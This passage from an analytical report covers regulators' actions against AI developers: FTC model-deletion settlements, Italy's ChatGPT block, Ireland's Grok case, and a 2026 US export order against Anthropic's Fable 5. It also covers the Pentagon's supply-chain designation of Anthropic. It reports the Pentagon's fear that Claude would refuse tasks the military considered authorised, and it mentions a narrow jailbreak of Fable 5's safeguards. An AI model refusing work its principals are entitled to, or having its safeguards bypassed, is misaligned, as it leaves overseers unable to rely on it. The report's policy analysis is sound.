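No published general text includes the two elements that were new in June, the worldwide licence for a model and the promise to coordinate. Most of the elements that did reach binding or voluntary texts predate June.

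Less than six months had passed, though, and export rules take longer. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and it took 18 months to publish the replacement, even though it had years of experience with the subject. A rule on access to models would be harder to write, because officials would first have to decide whether using a model is an export. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October, may take up the matter sooner. Its report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

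## Earlier orders and settlements that were copied or withdrawn

Six months is too little time to see what other officials will do with the June order, but some of regulators' earlier interventions in AI products are now five years old. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies destroy AI models built on data they had no right to use. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks, and a year later Ireland's regulator got the social network X to stop training its Grok model on some users' posts. Like Anthropic, these companies complied or settled before a court ruled, so other regulators had no judgment to follow when deciding whether to ask for the same thing.

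### How the FTC came to demand the deletion of models

A company that deletes improperly collected data can still profit from a model trained on that data. The FTC's solution is to make the company delete the model too, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company had promised to use facial recognition only on the photos of users who turned the feature on, but had switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos and videos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum settled and agreed to delete those files, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.

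Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) called the deletion of models unprecedented. But in 2019 the FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed by then, and few developers would have thought their own company resembled it. Everalbum's users did not lose a service either, because the Ever app had closed by the time of the settlement.

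According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the FTC proposed the Everalbum settlement on 11 January 2021. President Biden took office nine days later, and in May the commissioners voted 4-0 to make the settlement final, so the remedy survived its first change of government. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* (2021) reported that a privacy group also persuaded the FTC to publish Everalbum's compliance report.

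The remedy reappeared in March 2022 in a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC (2022) said that the companies had collected children's data without proper notice to parents or parental consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* noted that the FTC had never used the remedy under the children's privacy law before.

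The FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained an algorithm on the children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) noted this and suggested that deletion might become a standard penalty whether or not a model was the real issue. The Kurbo clause is good evidence that Everalbum had become a template, because officials designing a remedy around Kurbo's conduct would have had no obvious reason to include algorithms.

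In December 2023 the FTC used the remedy against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC (2023) described thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow customers, search them or call the police. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built on them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. The FTC's main complaint was that Rite Aid had used a faulty system carelessly, so the case extended the remedy beyond companies that had obtained data by deception or without consent.

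### Settlements that lawyers read like case law

The FTC repeated this remedy without testing its legality in a contested court case. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) explains how such settlements can shape the behaviour of companies that never signed them. Of the 154 privacy complaints Solove and Hartzog reviewed, all but six came with a settlement, and only one FTC privacy case had produced a judicial opinion. Legally, each settlement is like a contract between the FTC and one company, but they argued that together the settlements work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

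FTC settlements influence other companies largely because they are published. The agency releases its complaint together with the settlement, so other companies can see which conduct it considers illegal and what terms it will demand. Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every settlement as soon as it came out. Many state consumer laws also refer to the FTC's interpretations, so a settlement can influence cases the agency never handles.

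The FTC intended this. Joel Winston, a former official, said the agency could pursue only a small fraction of violations and therefore designed cases to send a message to similar companies. Toby Levin, a former staff attorney, recalled that internal memos cited earlier complaints and settlements as precedent for new ones. This is agency practice in the sense used for the June order, but the FTC built it over more than 15 years, mostly in public.

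Companies had good reasons to settle. The FTC usually could not fine them for a first violation, and they could settle without admitting wrongdoing. If they fought and lost, the ruling could become a precedent against them. But more than half of the settlements had terms lasting 20 years, and each violation of a settlement could cost up to $16,000. Settlements also burdened other companies, which had no say in the terms beyond a public comment period.

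Solove and Hartzog recognised that the FTC could impose terms on a small company and then expect large ones to follow. They thought it had not done so, because it had also pursued companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The deletion cases are less reassuring because the companies involved had less reason to defend a model than a developer whose whole business depends on one. Everalbum's app had closed, Rite Aid was bankrupt, and Kurbo was a small part of WW. It is therefore unclear whether the deletion remedy would survive a challenge from such a developer.

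Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek argued in 2014 that the agency's case-by-case method of making law had failed to define unfair competition, according to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*. They wanted formal guidelines. Their article was about competition rather than privacy, but it concerned the same section of the FTC Act.

The courts have only partly supported Solove and Hartzog. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority to sue the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security. The judges thought earlier complaints could help a company understand what the law required, but agreed with Wyndham that the settlements were of little use for this. Companies may therefore follow the FTC's remedies closely even though a court would not treat them as law.

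### The Rytr settlement and its reversal

A settlement that no judge has approved is also easier for the agency to abandon. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of helping its customers deceive shoppers, because some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the settlement on 16 December 2024, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. A month later a new president took office, and Ferguson became chairman.

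The commission cancelled the whole settlement on 22 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. Its main reason, given in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025), was that the complaint had not described a violation of the law. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive only in certain circumstances, such as when it supplies the deceptive material itself or has reason to know that its customers will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or show that any harm to consumers outweighed the tool's benefits.

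The commissioners borrowed much of this reasoning from the two dissents. They repeated Ferguson's argument that the theory against Rytr would also condemn companies that make pencils, printers or any other tool someone might use to make a false advertisement.

The other reason was political. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and settlements and change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* (2025), the Rytr decision was the first to carry out that instruction. The commissioners connected the two reasons by arguing that a restriction not based on a legal violation protects nobody and can only be a burden.

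The FTC could withdraw the order easily because Rytr agreed. The agency may reopen an old order whenever it thinks the public interest requires it, but it normally has to give the company 30 days to respond. Rytr waived that right, and nobody had to argue for keeping the settlement. A company has little reason to oppose being released from an order, so settlements of this kind depend on the regulator's continued support.

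Reversing the Rytr order did not undo the deletion remedy, since that order had only required Rytr to drop a feature. The FTC has not announced that it is cancelling the Everalbum, WW or Rite Aid settlements, and it said it would keep punishing companies that lie about what their AI can do. But the review under the Action Plan covers every past order, so the deletion settlements could be reversed too.

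### Clarifai deletes its models without an order

A 2026 case suggests that the FTC has lost interest in the remedy without formally giving it up. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid violated its own privacy policy by giving Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data. Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, trained models on the photos.

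The Rite Aid settlement required the company to tell outside firms to delete images and algorithms, and the FTC could have reused that clause. The FTC (2026) listed no similar term in its settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The companies only had to stop misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The announcement did not mention Everalbum, WW or Rite Aid. The FTC now had two voting commissioners, both Republicans, and might have had a narrower view of its powers. It may also have settled for less because the events were 12 years old and Clarifai was not a defendant.

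*Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC used to demand that companies delete such models, but the published settlement did not require it. Clarifai might have learned from the earlier cases what regulators expect, or it might have responded to press coverage and to Trahan, who thought the FTC had settled for too little. Companies can keep meeting a regulator's earlier demands after the regulator drops them, but one company under congressional scrutiny is weak evidence that this is common.

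### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to stop OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy (Garante, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). Ten days earlier, a leak had exposed some users' conversations and payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked access from the country.

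OpenAI then negotiated. It offered a meeting on 3 April, spoke to the Garante by video two days later, and asked the authority to lift the order. The Garante responded in public with its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), in Italian and English. It listed nine measures and undertook to suspend the block once OpenAI had carried out seven of them, which it had to do by 30 April. Those seven required OpenAI to:

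- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, and show it to Italian users before they registered
- let people object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT
- let people correct false personal information in ChatGPT's answers, or have it erased if correction was impossible
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own legitimate interest instead
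- ask Italian users their age and keep out minors

OpenAI had later deadlines for the two remaining measures, which were to submit a plan for proper age checks and to run an information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante reserved the right to intervene again if OpenAI did too little, much as Lutnick did with Anthropic.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and introduced a form that let EU citizens opt out of having their data used for training. The Garante had demanded such a form only for people connecting from Italy. OpenAI extended it to the rest of the EU, probably because it expected other regulators to ask for one or because a single European form was simpler than a separate Italian one.

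Other European authorities did not copy the block. On 13 April 2023 they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT through the European Data Protection Board, where they coordinate. That gave each of them a reason to wait for a common position. The Garante used the same power again in January 2025, when it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The DeepSeek order may not have resulted from the one against OpenAI, because the Garante had used emergency limits before ChatGPT. Its website lists an interview in which its president called its action over TikTok a precedent for other social networks.

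### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for telling users too little, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign, a longer version of a measure it had demanded in 2023. OpenAI challenged the decision in court, which it had not done in 2023.

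The court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025, and the decision later disappeared from the Garante's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the €15 million fine and the campaign the Garante had ordered, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

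OpenAI won on jurisdiction. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. By the time of the fine, Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. The judge found it unnecessary to decide the remaining arguments, including whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training or should have notified the Garante of the leak, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

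The judgment concerned the 2024 decision, not the 2023 order, so no court has ruled on whether the nine measures were justified. Under the judgment, a national authority that wants to restrict a developer whose European head office is in another country must generally go through the lead authority, except for temporary measures in urgent cases. The Garante could act against DeepSeek on its own because the Chinese operators had no office in the EU.

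### Ireland's settlement with X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead data protection authority for many technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Dublin. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to restrict X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the first time it had used this urgent power. Within days X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made that commitment permanent and the commission dropped the case, so the court never decided whether a company may train a model on public posts without its users' consent.

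The undertaking applied only to X and to three months of posts, so it gave other developers little guidance. But the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the use of personal data to train AI models more generally. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, three and a half months after the case ended. It advised that a developer may sometimes rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training a model on personal data, if it needs the data for that purpose and people's own interests do not outweigh the developer's.

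Some of the safeguards the board suggested resemble those in the Garante's order, including clear public information, an unconditional right to opt out and media campaigns. But the GDPR already includes the rights to information and to object, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the board was following Italy. The board also advised that when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the data set or, if that is proportionate, the model. This remedy is close to the FTC's in Everalbum and is now available in principle to regulators across Europe.

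The opinion is guidance and does not order any company to do anything. The dispute over Grok continued, and in April 2025 the Irish commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train it, because the undertaking had ended the court case but left open whether X had broken the law.

### Why some remedies spread and others did not

| Case | What the regulator demanded | What the company did | Who used the remedy again | What officials or courts later undid |
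|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Deletion of models built on users' photos | Settled | The FTC, against WW and Rite Aid | Nothing so far |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Destruction of algorithms derived from children's data, and $1.5 million | Settled | The FTC, against Rite Aid | Nothing so far |
| ChatGPT in Italy (2023) | A halt to data processing, then nine measures | Blocked Italy, then negotiated its return | The Garante halted DeepSeek's processing in 2025; OpenAI offered the opt-out across the EU | The Garante suspended the halt; a court annulled the later fine and campaign |
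| Rite Aid (2023) | A five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance, and deletion of images and algorithms | Settled | Not the FTC in the OkCupid case | Nothing so far |
| Grok in Ireland (2024) | A halt to training on some public posts | Gave an undertaking | The European board addressed the general question | Nothing so far, but an inquiry followed |
| Rytr (2024) | An end to AI-written reviews | Settled | No known case | The FTC cancelled the settlement |

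The Everalbum and Rytr settlements both went through a change of government, but they differed in political support. Commissioners from both parties had backed the Everalbum terms. Two commissioners opposed the Rytr terms from the start, and one of them took over the agency a month after the vote. The Rite Aid vote was also unanimous, but all three commissioners at the time were Democrats, so it is weaker evidence of whether a later commission would defend the remedy.

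Publishing the reasons for the remedies helped them spread but also exposed them to criticism. Officials and lawyers could read and copy the deletion clause, and Ferguson could read the Rytr complaint and criticize it in detail. A remedy is harder to dismiss when it is linked to a clearly described violation than when it is aimed at what customers might do with a product. The June order resembles the Rytr case in this respect, because Commerce feared what foreign users might do with Fable 5.

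In Europe, the coordinating board spread the Irish case further than the Irish commission could have alone, by turning a narrow agreement with one company into advice for every national authority. The same system stopped Italy from punishing OpenAI after Ireland had taken the lead. The United States has no comparable body for orders to AI developers, so a letter from Commerce can remain in force without any other agency's agreement, but no one is responsible for turning it into guidance for other agencies. The policy ends when Commerce changes its mind, as it did about the AI Diffusion Rule.

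Another regulator could copy the nine measures, with their deadlines and legal basis, from the Garante's website. To copy the June order, it would have to rely on a private letter that Bloomberg obtained and on Anthropic's account of how it fixed the problem.

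## How a developer weighs obeying against contesting

Everalbum, Rite Aid and OpenAI in Italy all gave way before a court could rule, as Anthropic did in June. A developer that receives an order can obey quietly, obey while objecting in public, negotiate, sue, or combine several of these. A developer can also try to avoid an order by restricting a model before anyone tells it to.

### What each choice costs

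A developer can hardly defy an export order outright. Under section 4819 of title 50, a wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. As of 2025, the maximum per violation was $374,474 (the statute's $300,000, adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If Commerce counted each foreign customer as one violation, a thousand customers could cost a developer about $374 million. Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting at all, which would hurt a company with customers around the world more than the fines.

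Obeying a shutdown order costs a developer sales. Anthropic has not published what it lost in its 18-day shutdown, but its accounts set an upper limit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second. The second quarter, which included the whole shutdown, therefore brought in about $11.6 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion for every 18 days across all products.

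The actual loss must have been much smaller. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on those other models. It put the price of Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, the units in which developers bill for text, and the Opus models at $25. A customer who switched to Opus 4.8 during the shutdown was still paying Anthropic, though at half the rate. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but Zvi attributes this to unpopular models, customers' dislike of the data-retention rule and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and does not list the June order as a cause.

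Anthropic was planning to go public when the order came, and had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission 11 days earlier, on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). FutureSearch expected the order to slow the commission's review, because the prospectus would have to explain that the government could switch off the company's main product. On 18 June it cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88 per cent to 78 per cent. It also lowered the bottom of its range for the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion, but barely changed its central forecast. After Commerce lifted the order, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the order's effect on these worst cases had disappeared.

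These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest why a company preparing a share sale would want a quick end to the dispute even if its lost sales were modest. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before FutureSearch's central date. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic still listed the June order among the risks in its prospectus and warned that the government could take similar action again.

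Anthropic could have afforded to sue, since it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. The main drawbacks would have been delay and lost goodwill. Anthropic would have had to keep obeying the licence requirement during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it. It would also have been suing the officials whose agreement it needed to bring the models back sooner. Negotiating was faster, but it led to the promises that Lutnick wrote into his letter of 30 June.

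A public objection costs much less than a lawsuit and may have some legal value later. When prosecutors cited Apple's history of unlocking phones, the Brooklyn judge could answer that Apple had never contested the earlier orders. A developer that obeys under protest makes it harder for officials to claim that it accepted their authority.

A developer that restricts a model early can choose the terms. OpenAI held back only the most dangerous skills of GPT-6 Astra in September, so ordinary customers could still use the model, whereas the June order cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 entirely. But the developer loses some sales, may let a rival get ahead, and has no guarantee that officials will be satisfied. Anthropic received an order even though it had already kept Mythos 5 from the public and given Fable 5 stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models.

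### Foreign customers and governments

The order most affected people who had no part in the dispute and little influence over its outcome. Keir Starmer failed to get an exemption for British users, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. Businesses outside the United States could only wait. Anthropic's partnership with the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services covers 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and a rule barring foreign persons from certain models would cut off almost any customer like that from those models.

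A lawsuit by Anthropic might have reassured such customers that the company would defend their access, but it would not have restored the models any sooner unless a judge suspended the order. It also could not have removed their worry, which is more about the US government than about Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees and keep openly downloadable models in reserve, and this advice applies to every American supplier. If a European ministry moved some of its work to an open Chinese model because of the June order, OpenAI and Google would lose a customer too. No public figures show how many customers did this. By mid-July, customers had a strong alternative in Kimi K3.

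### The reasons the companies gave

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said it had a legal duty to comply with the order but called the order a mistake. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak is reason enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards are open to such jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance is probably impossible for now.

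In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A few days before the letter came, its chief executive, Amodei, had written in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

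The two positions are consistent. Anthropic objected to how Commerce had used its power, and asking Congress to create a blocking power implies that existing law does not already provide one. That argument could have supported a lawsuit, but Anthropic also had a reason to avoid one, because losing might have left Commerce with a broad power and none of the safeguards Amodei wanted. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding", which suggests it expected to settle.

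OpenAI responded similarly two weeks later to a request it was free to refuse. It limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners but said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, Gold reported. OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, since the delay was short and it was not yet losing existing customers, and its objection was to what officials might ask for in the future.

Neither company's statement explains why it did not go to court.

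### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

A few months earlier Anthropic had refused a government demand and accepted the consequences. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises its court filing.

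The talks ended with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, meeting Amodei on 24 February 2026 and giving him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree and argued that current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

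The dispute was over contract terms, so Anthropic broke no law by refusing. But President Trump told all federal agencies that month to stop using its models. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed from its own systems within 180 days.

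Estimates of the cost vary widely. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus as Mint reported it. But Anthropic also claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this figure is the company's own and that no court has endorsed it. Both figures could be right, because the revenue share is a poor measure of contracts Anthropic might have won, or of business lost when contractors dropped Claude to protect their own Pentagon work. In the prospectus, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also warns that the fight could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

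Investors do not seem to have been put off for long. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company had raised in a stock market debut. On the morning after trading began, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. By then the shares had slipped from a first-day close of $97.17 to about $87, still above the offer price of $83, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The interview may have had little to do with the drop, since the article describes the price as already falling when Michael spoke, and new shares often swing in their first days.

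Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge his designations in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one made under a defence procurement law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law lets agencies exclude products whose makers could manipulate them. Judge Katsas, who also wrote the opinion in the Changji Esquel export case, found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends "on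 what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

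On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court is not known to have decided by early December. The second designation therefore remains in force, and the win in California has not reopened Pentagon work to Claude, because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

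The defeat also matters to companies that were never part of the dispute. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has an interest in describing the ruling broadly, and the ruling does not bar its products from the rest of the government. But because Anthropic contested the Pentagon's terms instead of accepting them, any supplier whose software refuses certain tasks now has to reckon with a decision by the main court for such cases.

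The government has kept using these laws. In early December, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) described new restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that supply-chain powers were becoming more important. Officials have traditionally applied the label to companies like DeepSeek, so the restrictions are poor evidence that the Anthropic case encouraged them.

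### Giving up a case to protect a rule

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished one-shotters, who go to court rarely, from repeat players, who expect to return often and so can care more about future rules than about the case in front of them. Someone suing over a car accident is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The insurer can settle the cases it fears losing, even at a high price, and take to judgment the ones likely to produce a ruling it can use later. Its opponents accept the settlements because they have little stake in future rules, so over many cases the rules come to favor the insurer.

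Legion behaved like a one-shotter. It wanted its drafting software to work again and dropped the lawsuit when it did. Commerce is the clearest repeat player in the June episode, because it regularly sends "is informed" letters and will defend its export powers for decades. Galanter would have expected an agency with a doubtful legal position to lift the order before a judge could examine it, as Commerce did. But an agency that believed Anthropic had fixed the problem would also have lifted the order, and nothing public shows which consideration mattered more.

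Anthropic is also a repeat player, but its position is weaker because it needs officials' cooperation at every release. A long wait for a favourable ruling would have hurt it far more than it would hurt Commerce. Anthropic gave up the case and defended the rule only by objecting in public. The objection binds nobody, but the legal question remains open for a developer with better facts.

Officials also have a reputation to consider. The economist Reinhard Selten studied this kind of problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), using the example of a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local merchant decides whether to open a competing shop. If he stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If he opens, the chain can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and both earn nothing. Fighting the first merchant costs the chain 2, but if it scares off the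 others, the chain earns 3 more in every later town than it would by sharing.

Selten then showed that the threat is not credible if everyone reasons strictly. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain would share the market. The merchants can work this out, so fighting in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but doubted that sensible people would follow it, so he called it a paradox. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the paradox disappears if the merchants suspect, even slightly, that the chain might enjoy a fight, because the chain then gains by behaving as if it did.

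The government is like the chain store in Selten's game, and each developer decides in turn whether to refuse a demand. Punishing a refusal hurts officials too. The Pentagon relied on Claude during the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Judge Lin's finding about a "public example" closely resembles Selten's price war. Developers also have reason to suspect that some officials want the fight, since Hegseth celebrated the June export order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. In Selten's game, the argument that the threat isn't credible starts from a known last round, but here no final release is in sight. OpenAI's quick agreement to delay GPT-5.6 is what the theory predicts, though a company already worried about the model might have agreed anyway.

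A developer could try to build its own reputation for making orders difficult for the government. Anthropic's experience is discouraging. It had refused the Pentagon's terms in February and challenged the March designations in court, but Commerce still sent it an order in June. Rozenshtein mentioned that the order might have been part of a campaign to punish the company. If so, its reputation for resistance may have made matters worse.

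### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. They show how the choice works, and none of them is an estimate of what happened in June.

Suppose an order costs a developer 100, counting lost sales, unhappy customers and everything else. The developer has ten more releases ahead, and an order at any of them would also cost 100. If it obeys now, the chance of an order at each later release is 0.3. If it sues and wins, the chance falls to 0.05, because officials would need a different legal basis. If it sues and loses, officials become bolder and the chance rises to 0.5. Suing costs another 90 in fees, delay and lost goodwill, whatever the result, and the developer has to obey the first order in the meantime.

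| Choice | Cost now | Expected cost of later orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 100 | 10 × 0.3 × 100 = 300 | 400 |
| Sue and win | 190 | 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50 | 240 |
| Sue and lose | 190 | 10 × 0.5 × 100 = 500 | 690 |

Obeying costs the developer 400, while suing costs 240 if it wins and 690 if it loses. If *q* is its chance of winning, suing costs 190 + 50*q* + 500(1 − *q*) on average, which simplifies to 690 − 450*q*. That is less than 400 only if *q* is greater than 290/450, or about 0.64. With an even chance of winning, suing costs 465 on average, 65 more than obeying.

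Suppose four rivals also have ten releases ahead, and the ruling changes their chances of an order in the same way. If the first developer obeys, each rival expects later orders to cost it 300. If the first developer sues with an even chance of winning, each rival expects to pay 275, the average of 50 and 500. Each rival therefore gains 25 and spends nothing on the lawsuit. Together the rivals gain 100 and the developer that sues loses 65, so the industry is 35 better off.

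The company that receives the letter doesn't sue, because it would lose more than it gained. Any of the five would make the same calculation, and each would prefer that another company sue. The rivals could solve this by contributing money. If each put 20 towards the case, the developer would come out 15 ahead and each rival 5 ahead. They could also offer cheaper support, such as filing briefs. According to Anthropic's petition, outsiders filed 15 supporting briefs in the Pentagon case, but a brief does not make up for lost business or bad relations with officials.

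The rivals would rather the developer obeyed if its chance of winning is below 0.44, because a defeat would hurt them too. The telecommunications and internet companies that received surveillance orders after Yahoo lost its case were hurt in this way.

### Which numbers nobody knows

Every input in the example is uncertain, and the most important is the chance of another order after obeying. If it were below 0.14 per release, obeying would cost less than the 240 that a victory costs, so suing would not pay even for a developer certain to win. The record since June suggests that the chance is low. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released at least eight more frontier models by early December without a known order. If the chance had been 0.3 for each release, and the releases were independent, the probability of eight releases without an order would have been only about 6 per cent. But this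 counts only public orders, and no outsider knows what officials asked for in private. Counting the request that delayed GPT-5.6 as an order would give one in nine, or about 0.11.

In June, the developer's chance of winning was probably poor. Courts review export orders so narrowly that few lawyers would have put the chance as high as 0.64, even if they strongly doubted that using a model remotely is an export.

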